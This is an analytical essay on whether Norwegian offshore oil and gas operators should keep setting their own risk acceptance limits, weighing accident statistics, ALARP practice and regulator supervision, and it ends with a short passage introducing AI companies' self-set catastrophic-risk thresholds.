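Ersdal calls acceptance criteria "a method, not a goal", and says the goal is low risk and further risk reduction. Abrahamsen and colleagues make the same point in terms of function-based regulation. Norwegian rules generally let companies choose the means, but for risk management they prescribe one, the acceptance criterion. If internal control justifies letting operators choose their own limits, it could equally justify letting them choose how to ensure that risk is low enough.

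In the regime without limits that the reviewers sketch, the regulations would require companies to:

- use risk analysis actively to understand the risk and compare solutions;
- emphasise robustness, so that the platform can cope with surprises;
- protect people, the environment and property to at least a minimum level;
- have processes for reducing risk, including continuous improvement.

The regulator would supervise how companies do these things. Risk analyses would still identify hazards, estimate the effect of measures and inform the manager who has to decide whether a platform is safe enough. The reviewers argue that none of these tasks requires a limit fixed in advance.

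The minimum level would still need a definition, and the reviewers offer a qualitative one. A company would have to argue that the risk to people, the environment and property is no higher than the level established in the industry today. It would have to consider possible accidents and their consequences, the barriers against them, probabilities, the strength of the knowledge and the platform's robustness. This is still a criterion, so a company could stop looking for improvements once it had met it. Unlike a FAR of 10, it becomes stricter as the industry improves, without anyone having to revise it, but it also becomes laxer if the whole industry becomes careless. The version that Aven and colleagues presented in 2021 addresses this by adding that the industry's level must itself be acceptable. Somebody must still decide what is acceptable, which the fixed limits were meant to settle.

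For reductions beyond the minimum, the reviewers propose a stepwise test for each possible measure:

1. If the measure improves safety and costs little, adopt it.
2. If the uncertainties are small enough for a meaningful cost-benefit analysis, do one, and adopt the measure if the result is favourable.
3. Consider adopting the measure if it would reduce uncertainty or make the platform more robust.

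Clearer labels on the valves would pass at the first step, without any analysis. At the second step, the operator could compare the two designs with FARs of 4 and 2. The safer one costs 10 million kroner more and prevents harm worth almost 16 million, so the operator would choose it. The limit of 10, which both designs meet, gave no reason to do so. The second barrier behind the untried seals would reach the third step, because nobody can calculate its benefit. When the possible consequences and the uncertainties are both large, the reviewers put most weight on this step and on how the platform would cope with extreme accidents.

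For familiar equipment, the test could be weaker than the present law. The gas detection system in the first section, which cost a fifth more than the harm it prevented was worth, is too expensive for the first step and fails the second. Under the third, the operator need only consider installing it, whereas Section 11 would probably require it. The reviewers warn that using ordinary cost-benefit analysis as the criterion shifts the emphasis from protection towards growth, and that it cannot establish disproportion. To be consistent with that warning, the second step would have to count safety benefits several times over, as British offshore operators do. Otherwise, operators applying the test would reject measures that they now have a duty to adopt.

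The reviewers also describe a less formal alternative, in which the company sets out all the advantages and disadvantages of a measure and managers weigh them. They think having a systematic process matters more than which process a company uses. That is reasonable for a company that wants to improve, but one that does not could easily use this much discretion to reject an inconvenient measure, and an inspector would have few grounds to object. The reviewers acknowledge that inspections would become more difficult, because it is not always easy to see which criteria a company has applied, and that companies might struggle to document their qualitative assessments. They expect further development of the methods to solve the documentation problem.

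If the requirement were dropped, companies could still keep limits voluntarily. The reviewers think practice might continue much as it is now unless the authorities explained clearly what they wanted instead. But the regulator could no longer tell companies what their limits had to cover. Without Section 9's requirement for a separate criterion for groups at particular risk, an operator could check only the average risk for everyone on board. The general rules would still require it to protect people near the process equipment adequately, but it could complete its calculation without finding out that they were at greater risk.

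## Have operators' own limits made the Norwegian shelf safer?

Norwegian operators have had to choose their own risk limits since 1991. Vinnem found that almost every operator used a fatal accident rate (FAR) of 10 as its upper limit for the average risk to everyone on a production installation. For the most exposed group on board, most companies used 20 and one used 25. As of 2021, all of them had kept the average limit unchanged for more than 20 years. Vinnem estimated from accident statistics that the risk itself had fallen by almost a factor of ten.

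This uniformity fits badly with the argument that operators should set limits because they know their own installations. If operators had fitted their limits to their platforms, they would probably have used different figures for an old, crowded platform and a new one. The limits for the most exposed group differ a little, which could matter. The ten process workers in the earlier example, with a FAR of about 23, would exceed the limit at most companies but not at the one that used 25.

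### How much risk the limit allows

A FAR is easier to judge as a number of deaths. People worked 27.8 million hours on Norwegian production installations in 2020. They also live on board between shifts and can die in an accident then, so Vinnem counts 24 hours of exposure for every 12 hours of work, or about 55.5 million hours in all. The number of deaths a year that a FAR of 10 allows is therefore:

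10 × 55,500,000 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 5.5

Vinnem's report equates the limit with about one death every second year, but that rate corresponds to a FAR of 1. Correcting the error strengthens his argument, because the limit is ten times further from the accident record than his figure implies.

From 1981 to 2000, 13 people died on production installations. From 2001 to 2020 there were two fatal accidents, the second on Oseberg B in 2009. On mobile units, such as drilling rigs, ten people died in the earlier period and three in the later one. At the 2020 level of activity, a FAR of 10 would have allowed about 110 deaths on production installations over 20 years. Even the 13 earlier deaths were probably well within that limit. They average 0.65 a year, which would reach a FAR of 10 only if exposure had been as low as 6.5 million hours a year, less than an eighth of the 2020 figure.

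The death counts alone fell by less than a factor of ten, by about 6.5 times for production installations and 3.3 times for mobile units. An increase in hours worked could account for some of the difference. The fall on production installations is unlikely to be due to chance. If the risk and the hours had been the same in both periods, and each death a separate accident, the probability of two or fewer of the 15 deaths falling in the later period would be about 0.4 per cent. For mobile units, the probability of three or fewer out of 13 is about 5 per cent, so the evidence there is weaker. The choice of years also matters a great deal, because a count that began one year earlier would include the 123 deaths from the capsizing of the *Alexander L. Kielland* in 1980.

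The FAR has to be converted into one person's yearly risk before the Norwegian limit can be compared with the British one. Someone who spends a third of the year offshore is exposed for 2,920 hours, so their yearly risk of death is the FAR × 2,920 ÷ 100,000,000. A FAR of 10 gives a risk of about 3 in 10,000, and HSE's outer limit of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a FAR of about 34.

| Limit or estimate | FAR | Yearly risk to one person |
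|---|---|---|
| Britain's outer limit for workers | 34 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One operator's limit for the most exposed group | 25 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Most operators' limit for the most exposed group | 20 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Nearly all operators' average limit | 10 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Estimated risk on production installations, including major accidents | Just over 1 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| Recorded deaths on production installations, 20 years to 2021 | 0.17 | 1 in 200,000 |

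The limit operators set for themselves was more than three times stricter than the British outer limit. Vinnem's report also gives a British limit of 1 in 10,000 for existing installations, which would be stricter than the Norwegian one, but HSE's guidance gives 1 in 1,000 for both existing and new installations.

Neither limit was close to the actual risk, as far as it can be estimated. Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, calculates a recorded FAR of 0.17 for production installations and 0.67 for mobile drilling units, averaged over the 20 years to 2021. These are in effect rates for ordinary work accidents, because by his classification no major accident killed anyone in that period. For major accidents, he had earlier predicted a FAR of 0.59 on production installations and 1.40 on mobile units for 1990–2006, and he considers it realistic that these have since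 halved. Adding the halved figures to the recorded ones gives totals of about 0.5 and 1.4. His 2020 book with Willy Røed gives higher estimates, just over 1 and just over 2, which seem to include helicopter flights. By these estimates, the average risk on production installations is between a tenth and a twentieth of the limit.

### What did constrain new platforms

Vinnem concludes that the operators' limits have had little or no influence on the design and operation of conventional installations. For many years, the strictest criterion for new production installations has been the authorities' limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for main safety functions.

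This criterion can make the operator's limit redundant. Suppose a platform always has 100 people on board and an accident that disables a main safety function kills half of them. A FAR of 10 allows 0.088 expected deaths a year, so the operator's limit would allow such an accident about once in 570 years. The authorities' criterion allows each kind of load to cause one only once in 10,000 years. If five kinds of load are each just inside that criterion, as in the earlier example, such accidents happen about once in 2,200 years in total and contribute only about 2.6 to the FAR. The platform would reach a FAR of 10 only if it also had, for example, a fire that killed two people every 30 years.

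Technical rules that apply regardless of risk analysis results had a similar effect. The two that Vinnem calls the best known and most expensive require every installation under the petroleum regulations to have extensive firewater systems and free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity, which drop into the sea instead of being lowered on wires. Other rules require floating units to stay afloat after damage and platforms to withstand the worst credible process fire. Vinnem thinks these rules, together with the criterion for main safety functions, have counteracted the effects that the operators' high limits might otherwise have had.

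He does not list designs that changed because of one rule or another, so this is an expert's judgement of how projects work. Abrahamsen and colleagues, who differ with him on whether Norway should keep the limits, reached much the same view that the limits have rarely affected a platform's design.

Platforms without a permanent crew could become an important exception. Norway has recently installed some unmanned wellhead platforms with minimal safety systems. Crews visit them a few times a year, walking across a bridge from a specialised ship. Vinnem expects companies to install many more, including unmanned production platforms, and to keep safety systems to a minimum to save money. It is unclear how the criterion for main safety functions applies to a platform that is empty most of the time. The operator's own limit for the visiting crew would then be decisive.

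The operator's choice of unit for that limit would matter as much as the number. Suppose an operator accepts a yearly risk of death of 3 in 10,000 per person on a platform where each technician spends 100 hours a year. That allows a FAR of 300 during the visits. A technician who worked full time on such platforms, for 2,920 hours a year, would have a yearly risk of almost 0.9 per cent, nearly nine times the British outer limit. Companies seem to reason that a higher risk is tolerable because the visits are short. Vinnem objects that people should be equally well protected however long they stay, partly because some of them may do this work full time. A limit of 10 per 100 million hours, applied to the hours actually spent on the platform, would prevent this problem.

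### Why fewer people die

The best argument for operators' limits is that they could have made the shelf safer even if no finished platform ever came near them. Designers may have discarded poor concepts early because they expected them to exceed the limits, and accident statistics would not show this. However, the authorities' criterion would have excluded many of the same concepts, and a limit that stayed at 10 cannot by itself explain why deaths kept falling.

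Offshore work also became safer in places where operators had no such duty. According to Vinnem, the worldwide FAR for occupational accidents among members of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers fell from 3.0 in 2004 to 0.31 in 2021, also about a factor of ten. The association's statistics cover only its members, and Vinnem found a media report of two deaths in Ivory Coast waters in 2021 that they do not include, so some of the improvement may reflect which companies report. But the worldwide trend makes it likely that much of the Norwegian improvement came from things the industry shares, such as better equipment and working practices.

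Norway's recorded FAR of 0.17 on production installations is lower than the worldwide average of 0.66 for occupational accidents in 2011–2021, although the periods differ. Vinnem believes that Norway's strict regulations have worked. But those regulations include far more than operators' duty to set their own limits, and safety in Britain improved about as much after Piper Alpha with a published limit and safety cases instead. Norway also reports the highest frequency of severe injuries among the countries he compares, though they may define "severe" differently.

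The rules that constrained design explain less of the fall in deaths than one might expect. Most deaths on the installations in recent decades were from ordinary work accidents, while lifeboats, firewater and the criterion for main safety functions protect people in major accidents. Vinnem also lists two helicopter crashes, in 1997 and 2016, which killed 25 people in total, but none of these rules protects people in flight. No installation or ship with free-fall lifeboats has had to use them in a real emergency. Helicopters have carried out every emergency evacuation in the British and Norwegian sectors for 30 years. The lifeboats are there for an accident like Piper Alpha, when fire or an explosion keeps helicopters away, and the absence of such an accident does not show whether they would work.

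The same distinction weakens the comparison between the limit and the accident record. Section 9 of the Management Regulations requires criteria for major accident risk, whereas the recorded FAR mostly reflects other accidents. An operator could halve deaths from falls and dropped objects and have no reason to change its major accident limit. The stronger reason for calling the limit loose is that estimates that include major accidents are also far below it.

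### Why improvement stopped around 2013

Deaths are now so rare offshore that the regulator mainly follows other measures. Its yearly survey, RNNP (a Norwegian abbreviation for "risk level in Norwegian petroleum activity"), grew out of a dispute in the late 1990s. Unions and authorities feared that risk was rising, and some claimed that safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while company managers said it had never been better. Vinnem (2025) writes in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* that the parties quickly accepted the first results, published in 2001, as objective facts.

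For major accidents, RNNP counts near-misses such as gas leaks, loss of well control, ships on collision course and structural damage. Analysts weight each one by the number of deaths expected from an event of that type and severity on that type of installation, then divide the sum of the weights by the hours worked. For example, five leaks weighted 0.05 each and one well incident weighted 0.2 give 0.45 expected deaths. Over 50 million working hours, that is 0.9 per 100 million hours. The regulator publishes the result as an index, with 2005 set at 100.

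Near-misses with major accident potential fell from a peak of 120 in 2002 to between 30 and 40 in recent years, according to Havtil's (2026) summary of the 2025 survey. The number has been stable since 2013, apart from a dip to 26 in 2023. The summary gives 32 for both 2024 and 2025, but Havtil's press release on the same survey gives 34 for 2025. Hydrocarbon leaks above 0.1 kilograms a second fell from around 40 a year just after 2000 to six in 2012, and there were five in 2025. The weighted index has also fallen over time and levelled off. Nobody died in an accident on the shelf in 2025, though a worker died at the onshore plant at Mongstad.

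A FAR limit of 10 was in force both while near-misses fell by about two thirds and when they stopped falling. Other changes fit the timing better. Vinnem, who coordinated the RNNP survey for its first decade, credits it with starting the process that led to the improvement, so he is partly judging his own work. He also notes that the indicators stopped improving at about the time the oil price fell from over 100 dollars a barrel to around 20. He considers a causal link quite likely but says nobody has established one.

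A 2023 study by the consultancy Safetec describes how the oil price could have had this effect. After the collapse, suppliers had to renegotiate their contracts and got much worse terms, and Safetec concluded that this would increase the risk to workers, including from major accidents. Vinnem also sees a growing attitude among operators that "good enough is good enough". A more innocent explanation is that the easiest improvements come first. Havtil says the stable levels of recent years indicate that systematic improvement has become more challenging.

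If operators had lowered their limits as the risk fell, the limits might have required some action by 2013, when improvement stalled. No one tried this, so there is no evidence of how a tightening limit would have worked.

RNNP includes industry norms for how often safety equipment may fail in tests, some of which installations often exceed. The norm for emergency shutdown valves on risers is 1 per cent, and their three-year average failure rate in closure tests was above that in every year from 2011 to 2025. Downhole safety valves, which can shut a well below the seabed, have exceeded their norm of 2 per cent since 2013. Fire detectors, gas detectors and fire pumps have stayed within theirs. These norms are not risk acceptance criteria, but the valve results show that setting a demanding figure does not necessarily bring performance into line with it, even over more than a decade.

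Other evidence on safety is also mixed. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations, measured in hours, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, although companies spent more hours on maintenance than in earlier years. According to Havtil, more than 40 per cent of employees in the survey believe that inadequate maintenance has made safety worse. NITO, an engineers' union, took part in a joint report that found safety on the shelf stable and high but recorded growing concerns, particularly among employees.

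### What the accident record cannot show

Major accidents are so rare that decades without one are weak evidence about how likely they are. Havtil counts no major accident on a Norwegian offshore installation since 1990. The closest was in 2015, when a wave broke windows in the living quarters of the rig COSL Innovator, killing one person and injuring four. If accidents killing 50 people happened on Norwegian production installations once every 12 years on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 35 years. Such accidents would cause an average of about four deaths a year, a FAR of about 7.5 at 2020 levels of exposure. The death record makes a risk that close to the operators' limit unlikely, but it does not rule it out.

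The belief that the true figure is near 1 therefore depends on models and near-misses. Near-misses are better evidence than deaths because there are more of them, but to turn them into a level of risk, analysts must judge how often each kind would escalate. The regulator last changed the weights in 2020. In Havtil's press release, director general Sigve Knudsen warns that indicators based on past events offer "no guarantee for the future".

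A single severe incident can also raise the regulator's indicator for well control risk, as happened in 2025. That September, workers on the drilling rig Deepsea Bollsta were cutting a steel pipe that lined a well on the Troll field when gas trapped behind it rushed onto the rig. According to OE Digital's *Equinor Implements New BOP Rule After Deepsea Bollsta Gas Incident*, about 930 kilograms leaked before the blowout preventer, a set of valves that can seal the well, closed after 71 seconds. The gas did not ignite, and one person had minor injuries. The operator, Equinor, found that the incident could not have become an uncontrolled blowout, because the gas came from a limited pocket and not from the reservoir.

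A wrongly calibrated instrument had failed to detect the gas, and the crew had started cutting with the blowout preventer open. Equinor now requires crews to close the blowout preventer during this kind of work. A stricter limit on the rig's average FAR would probably not have prevented the incident, since the limit mainly affects design. Vinnem writes that working practices trigger more than half of all near-misses with major accident potential. If so, even a strict limit would address only part of the risk unless the analysis behind it took account of how people work.

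It is also not possible to compare strict operators with lenient ones, because nearly all of them used the same average limit and RNNP records too few near-misses to publish major accident results for each company. According to Vinnem, the only results it has published by company are for gas and oil leaks that did not ignite, without naming the companies. We therefore cannot tell whether the operator that allowed a FAR of 25 for its most exposed workers had more accidents than those that allowed 20. Even if it did, the cause could be the age of its platforms or the kind of work it does.

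The fall in deaths is also weak evidence that environmental risk fell. The 2004 subsea gas blowout on Snorre A was one of the most serious incidents on the shelf, but it killed nobody and so did not raise the recorded FAR. In the regulator's surveys, spill risk has not declined as clearly as risk to people. Operators set their own limits for spills too, but Vinnem gives no figures for them, so they cannot be checked against the spill record as a FAR of 10 can be checked against the death record. The evidence that operators' limits were loose covers only risk to people on board, and it is unknown whether their environmental limits were any tighter.

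## Would a duty to reduce risk work without a limit?

Operators' own limits have seldom changed the design of a Norwegian platform, so abolishing them would remove little direct protection. Protection would then depend on the duty to keep reducing risk under Section 11 of the Framework Regulations. In 2005, Aven and Vinnem thought that operators could do without limits. Aven still does, but Vinnem has changed his mind. Neither thinks the duty works well today.

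The direct evidence shows only how the duty to reduce risk has worked alongside limits that were easy to meet, not how it would work without a limit.

### What companies have done with the duty

Vinnem reports that the consultancy Preventor, in *ALARP-prosesser*, a 2006 study for the regulator, found that some companies were struggling with the duty. Some were practising negative ALARP, using the cost comparison to avoid following accepted safety practice.

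Suppose all recent platforms have insulated risers, although no regulation requires it. An operator developing a small field with an eight-year life calculates that insulation would cost 12 million kroner and prevent 0.02 deaths. That is 600 million kroner per death prevented, so the operator leaves the insulation out. The duty is meant to make operators look for measures beyond common practice. Even if the arithmetic is correct, this operator has used the duty's comparison of cost and benefit to do less than its competitors.

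Vinnem expects negative ALARP to spread if the limits are removed, but his own figures suggest that the limits hardly restrain it now. An operator whose platform has a FAR of about 1 could leave out many measures before reaching a limit of 10. Only a much tighter limit would stop this, so his point supports tightening the limits more than keeping them as they are.

The 2020 review by Abrahamsen and colleagues also finds that the duty is hard to apply as intended. The duty depends on somebody wanting to find new measures. Companies often judge proposed measures by their expected net present value, which reflects uncertainty poorly.

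The reviewers are more positive about design work. Specialists in subjects such as explosion safety increasingly work in the team that designs a platform, instead of sending in an analysis afterwards. They report having more influence, and project managers find their advice more useful. The teams often compare the risks of several solutions, which is much of what the duty requires, though not always as a managed process. Involving the specialists earlier seems to have brought about this improvement, and the duty and the limits seem to have contributed little.

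All of this is based on the experience of consultants and researchers who know the industry well. None of them counts how many measures operators considered, adopted or rejected, so it is unclear how common the good or bad practice is.

### Supervision that relied on trust

A company has less reason to take the duty seriously if nobody checks how it complies. In 2013 an expert group led by Ole Andreas Engen reviewed the safety regulations and their supervision for the Ministry of Labour. In its summary, which Vinnem reproduces, the group asked whether major accident risk was the regime's Achilles heel. Few of the people it interviewed talked about major accidents, although the regulator called the risk critical every year. The group concluded that a system of function-based rules and trust had obvious weaknesses in dealing with such accidents.

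The regulations and the regulator's practice did not provide for approval of risk analyses or make them central to supervision. The group wanted the authorities to consider changing this, and to put much more weight on how companies used acceptance criteria, risk analyses and risk reduction processes. It warned that the regulator might need more staff and expertise. Vinnem was a member of the group, and Engen later helped write the 2020 review that Vinnem criticises.

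According to Vinnem, the regulator took no concrete step on this advice until it received that review in December 2020. In the meantime, it worked on other parts of risk management, including guidance on safety barriers and a study of the worst credible process fire.

The Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined how the regulator had supervised the industry, mainly between 2013 and 2017. In the cases it studied, supervision had limited impact on how companies managed safety. The regulator trusted companies' written assurances too much, and several times it did not check whether companies had corrected the faults it had found.

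The Goliat platform, then operated by Eni, is the clearest example. Inspectors repeatedly found faults there between 2012 and 2017, including poor control of ignition sources, the equipment and activities that could set fire to leaking gas. Eni had to correct the poor ignition control before it could start using the platform. Eni said it had, and the regulator consented in January 2016, although the faults remained. The regulator had never used its power to fine a company, and it did not stop production at Goliat until autumn 2017, after someone had reported concerns about the electrical system.

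In another case, the drilling rig Songa Endurance had a serious incident in 2016 while working for Equinor, the largest operator. Five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 had many of the same underlying causes. After three of them, the regulator ordered Equinor to find out why its earlier improvements had not worked. Equinor's own investigation of the 2016 incident found that financial concerns had taken precedence over safety.

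The Office of the Auditor General chose its four cases for their risk and significance, so they do not represent supervision in general. It also found that the regulator generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well. Still, the cases suggest that the duty to reduce risk is hard to enforce. An inspector can find and describe faulty ignition control, which is a definite breach, but has nothing to inspect when an operator never thinks of a useful measure. A regulator that could not get known faults corrected would have had even more difficulty with measures that nobody had proposed.

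The same weakness would undermine a limit. If inspectors accept a company's word that it has repaired its electrical equipment, they may also accept its word that the platform meets a FAR of 5. The audit therefore supports better supervision under any of the reforms, but it is not evidence for either side of the dispute about limits.

Supervision has changed since then. A 2018 government white paper said the regulator should be "strong and clear", and the ministry later asked the consultancy Safetec whether this had happened. Haugen, Bye and colleagues (2022), including Vinnem, interviewed more than 50 people from the industry for *Evaluering av Petroleumstilsynet* and compared the regulator's reports from before and after the white paper. They concluded that the regulator had changed as the white paper expected and that this had affected the industry. They did not judge whether stricter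 supervision was the right way to reduce major accident risk, or whether the regulator had changed enough.

### Vinnem's explanation

In a 2007 book, Vinnem and Aven proposed replacing limits with the ALARP principle, which they expected to reduce risk more for the same cost. Vinnem has since changed his mind because, he says, the proposal presupposed a few large, robust operators willing to pay extra for safety.

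In 2001, large international companies with long experience of the Norwegian rules operated every production installation on the shelf. The oil price rose for most of the following decade. In 2005 the state began refunding exploration costs to attract more companies, and most of today's operators arrived after that. These newer companies paid more attention to costs and were less willing to contribute to the industry's joint work on standards and safety improvements. The older companies followed their example and cut staff, and many no longer have broad groups of specialists.

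When the oil price collapsed after 2013, all the companies concentrated on costs, and Vinnem finds that they kept doing so after the crisis ended. The regulator warned several times that cost-cutting was leading to more serious incidents. The industry denied any connection until a large fire at the Melkøya gas plant in 2020, after which some of its representatives had to concede that cost cuts could cause such incidents.

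He thinks that improved safety also makes companies less careful. Fatal accidents were regular in the 1970s, but they are now so rare that the fear of them may have faded. He compares this to drivers who regularly go 15 to 20 per cent over the speed limit. A car going 20 per cent faster has 44 per cent more energy in a crash, but these drivers ignore the difference because a serious crash seems so unlikely to them.

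As a result, he thinks, the industry has gradually replaced continuous improvement with the idea that present safety is "good enough". He finds this idea in RISP, the industry project that lets designers use simplified models for ordinary platforms. RISP's final report argues, with reference to ALARP, that the models should give a level of safety equal to today's, which would not require risk to keep falling.

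RISP's leaders told Vinnem that their method puts no less emphasis on risk reduction than traditional analyses do, but partly conceded that the emphasis in traditional analyses is too weak. Vinnem replies that traditional analyses at least usually end by recommending ways to reduce risk. Designers who spend less time on routine calculations could spend more time comparing solutions, but there is no evidence yet on whether they do.

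The timing is a problem for Vinnem's explanation. Preventor found negative ALARP in 2006, when the newcomers had hardly started and the oil price was rising. Vinnem also writes that the duty has never shaped the industry's work, so the newcomers may have made the situation worse but cannot have ruined something that used to work. The audit also counts against his explanation, since three of its four cases involved Equinor, one of the large, experienced companies on which the 2007 proposal relied.

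His description of the earlier period suggests that the companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, whatever their attitude to safety. When the regulator wanted something, they often found it better to agree than to risk a long legal dispute that would delay a development and reduce income. In a few cases, companies that challenged the regulator had to wait a year or more.

### A conflict of interest

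Abrahamsen and colleagues think the duty works poorly because companies and society have different interests. It demands safety measures until the cost is out of all proportion, which often goes further towards safety than companies consider reasonable. The reviewers write that the problem is not whether the industry is "mature" enough for the principle. They see no simple way to make it work better, and ask how anyone can expect companies to develop such processes actively when their values differ from society's.

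A measure in an earlier example cost 100 million kroner and was worth 200 million to society but only 50 million to the operator. Section 11 requires the operator to adopt it and lose 50 million. That loss would give a small newcomer and a large, experienced company the same reason to avoid finding the measure. This explains why the problem is older than the changes Vinnem describes.

Rules can still influence the operator's decision. Suppose the regulator can postpone production until it is satisfied with the operator's search for measures, and a postponement would cost the operator 300 million kroner. If the operator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a postponement, refusing the measure has an expected cost of 60 million, more than the 50 million it would save. The operator will then adopt the measure, although its values have not changed. British operators face a similar risk when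 they submit a safety case, which may be why the duty seems to work better in Britain.

The calculation depends on the regulator knowing about the measure, so it matters whether companies must document the measures they considered and rejected. Vinnem regards this documentation as a strength of the British system, and adds that British courts have given ALARP a much clearer legal basis than it has in Norway. Britain is therefore good evidence that a duty to reduce risk can work with a loose limit, but weak evidence that Norway could get the same result by deleting Section 9 of the Management Regulations.

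### Three regimes and four options

Abrahamsen and colleagues describe three possible regimes: one with no required limits, one where the authorities set some limits and operators don't have to set any, and the present system with improvements. They leave open whether a regime without required limits would keep the ALARP principle, because it can be seen as either a central principle or just one method of reducing risk.

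Vinnem added a fourth option and ranked all four. He prefers extended requirements, under which the authorities would decide or approve the level of operators' limits. His second choice is to keep the rules but change how the regulator supervises them, so that no company could leave a limit untouched for 20 years. His third is a system with limits only for the design of main safety functions. He advises against dropping limits altogether.

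He thinks that the design-only system would change little for existing installations, but he worries about how it would apply to unmanned platforms. Dropping all limits would have more serious disadvantages:

- Companies could not predict what the regulator would accept, especially for new technology.
- The regulator would have to judge each case separately and would find it harder to treat companies equally.
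- Companies could more easily present a decision made to save money as one based on risk, which he says has probably happened in a few cases.
- The public, politicians and industry would see the change as a weakening of supervision, however the regulator explained it.

He also points out that an inspector can easily disagree with the conclusion of a broad assessment but will find it much harder to show where it went wrong. If an operator argues in words that its platform is as safe as others, an inspector who doubts this may have to redo the whole assessment. But if the operator has calculated a FAR and compared it with a limit, the inspector can ask about particular inputs, such as the assumed frequency of gas leaks. This is an advantage as long as someone does question those inputs.

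The objection about appearances is weaker, because the regulator could announce new documentation duties when it dropped the limits. It would also be odd to keep an ineffective rule because people mistake it for a strict one.

Despite his ranking, Vinnem wanted the regulator to make no major change before 2030 and to try small adjustments in supervision first. New regulations would take several years, but supervision could change within months, mainly through a revision of the regulator's 2018 memorandum on risk management. Parliament had offered favourable tax terms to projects that submitted their plans by the end of 2022, so he expected many small developments before 2030. He expected very few afterwards, and wrote that it would be a paradox to change the system radically just before what might be the last projects.

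The same forecast weakens the case for his preferred reform, which would work mainly through the regulator's approval of development plans. To qualify for the tax terms, companies had to submit their plans by the end of 2022, so a later approval rule would miss them. If few new plans followed, the regulator would have little left to approve, and most of the remaining risk would be on installations already in operation, where better supervision could still have an effect.

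### Proactima's comparison of four approaches

Proactima compared the four possibilities in its 2023 follow-up for the regulator. Three of the four authors, Aven, Røed and Wiencke, had also worked on the 2020 review. The team rated each approach on 14 attributes, mostly taken from research on how to judge public policies. These included continuous improvement, transparency, clear responsibility, cooperation between the parties and the expertise required. Ratings ran in five steps from a large disadvantage to a large advantage, with written reasons. The table summarises the most important reasons.

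| Approach | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to set limits | Suits both familiar and new technology; makes managers responsible for decisions; leaves room for cooperation with workers | Risk reduction may not happen in practice; outsiders find decisions harder to follow; depends on skill and good intentions |
| Authorities set some limits, operators need not | Mostly between the approaches above and below | Mostly between the approaches above and below |
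| Present system with better methods | Familiar; needs few new rules; makes decisions more consistent | Tends to fix safety at its present level; analysts may in practice take decisions that belong to managers |
| Stricter limits over time | Encourages improvement, especially with familiar technology; a clear level is easy to explain | Companies may play with numbers instead of improving; hard to apply to new technology; installations would have different requirements |

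The team concluded that no approach stood out. It did not add up the ratings, because that would require a value judgement about how much each attribute matters. It suggested that the authorities might care most about being world-leading and continuing to improve, the unions about good safety for employees, and the companies about "good enough safety". Vinnem uses the same phrase to describe a recent decline, but Proactima treats it as a normal company interest.

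The team also tried the approaches on four kinds of decision. Early in the planning of an unmanned platform that crews reach by ship, analysts know too little to calculate the risk properly. A strict limit at that stage could cause trouble later if the design turns out not to meet it after the company has in effect chosen the concept. Limits work better for design details such as explosion walls, because more is known by then. Extending the life of an old installation raised much the same difficulties as planning a new type.

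The last case was a maintenance job on an operating platform. Crews normally assess such a job with a safe job analysis, which rates its risk by consequence, likelihood and strength of knowledge. They could use coloured categories as a criterion, but a FAR limit would be very difficult to apply to one job. A duty to look for improvements has an advantage here because it can cover design and also working practices, which are the source of many near-misses.

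The ratings are expert judgements and contain no new data on accidents or on companies' behaviour. All four authors agreed on them but acknowledge that another group could have reached different ones. They say stricter limits would have done better if they had believed that risk is an objective quantity that analysts can estimate precisely. They rejected that view, which is also inconsistent with the regulator's definition of risk. The middle approach was usually rated between its neighbours, so it had little chance of standing out.

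How the team defined the four approaches matters more. The one with stricter limits also includes better documentation of risk reduction, while the one without limits does not necessarily include even the ALARP principle. None of the four removes operator-set limits and also requires the operator to document which measures it rejected and why. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a duty to reduce risk would work without a limit if the regulator enforced it properly. On that question, the team only repeats that the ALARP principle has been difficult to apply in practice.

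The team says an approach without limits requires trust that companies want good safety and share the authorities' aims, and that specific requirements may be more suitable where that trust is missing. In its view, experienced companies could probably produce good analyses under any of the approaches, but inexperienced ones need more support from the regulations. This partly answers Vinnem's complaint that the 2020 review ignored the newcomers, but the team did not examine whether trust in the companies is justified.

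Havtil draws on the report in its further work on the criteria, including the wording of the requirements. The amendments it proposed in 2026 leave Section 9 unchanged, but Havtil could change its supervision without amending the regulations.

### What a trial could settle

The two sides predict different responses from companies if inspectors paid more attention to risk reduction, and Havtil could test these predictions by changing its supervision in stages. It could first require a few operators to give a written account of every measure they had considered, including their reasons for rejecting any. It could ask other operators to justify their limits and bring them closer to the actual risk. The rest would continue as before and join later, so the unequal treatment would be temporary.

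Accidents and near-misses would be of little use for measuring the result, because even a substantial improvement would be hard to confirm. The shelf has about 32 near-misses with major accident potential a year. Suppose half of them occur at operators under the new supervision, and the supervision cuts near-misses there by a quarter. After five years there would be about 60 near-misses at those operators and 80 at the others. If the supervision had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in eleven.

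Inspectors could instead count the measures that operators adopted without a rule or limit requiring them. Companies could inflate this number with trivial measures, so somebody would have to judge how much risk each one removed. A second team of analysts could also search the same platform for possible measures. If the operator found 12 and the second team found 15, with nine in common, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20, so the operator would have missed about eight. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same things.

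If written accounts led operators to adopt many more useful measures while their limits stayed at 10, the limits would look unnecessary. If the accounts mostly contained calculations that justified doing nothing, that would support Vinnem's warning about negative ALARP and his call for the authorities to set stricter limits. Comparing small newcomers with older companies would test the two explanations, because Vinnem's explanation implies that the newcomers would do worse, while a conflict of interest would affect both.

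The trial would still leave every operator with a limit, so the authorities would have to exempt some companies from Section 9 to find out whether they would behave worse without one. Starting with conventional platforms would be safest, because other rules already constrain their design, and starting with unmanned platforms would be riskiest.

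## Who sets catastrophic-risk thresholds for AI

The companies that build the most capable AI models set their own catastrophic-risk thresholds. These are the levels of AI capability or risk at which a company says it will add safeguards, withhold a model or stop developing it. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since made rules about these policies, but none specifies how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

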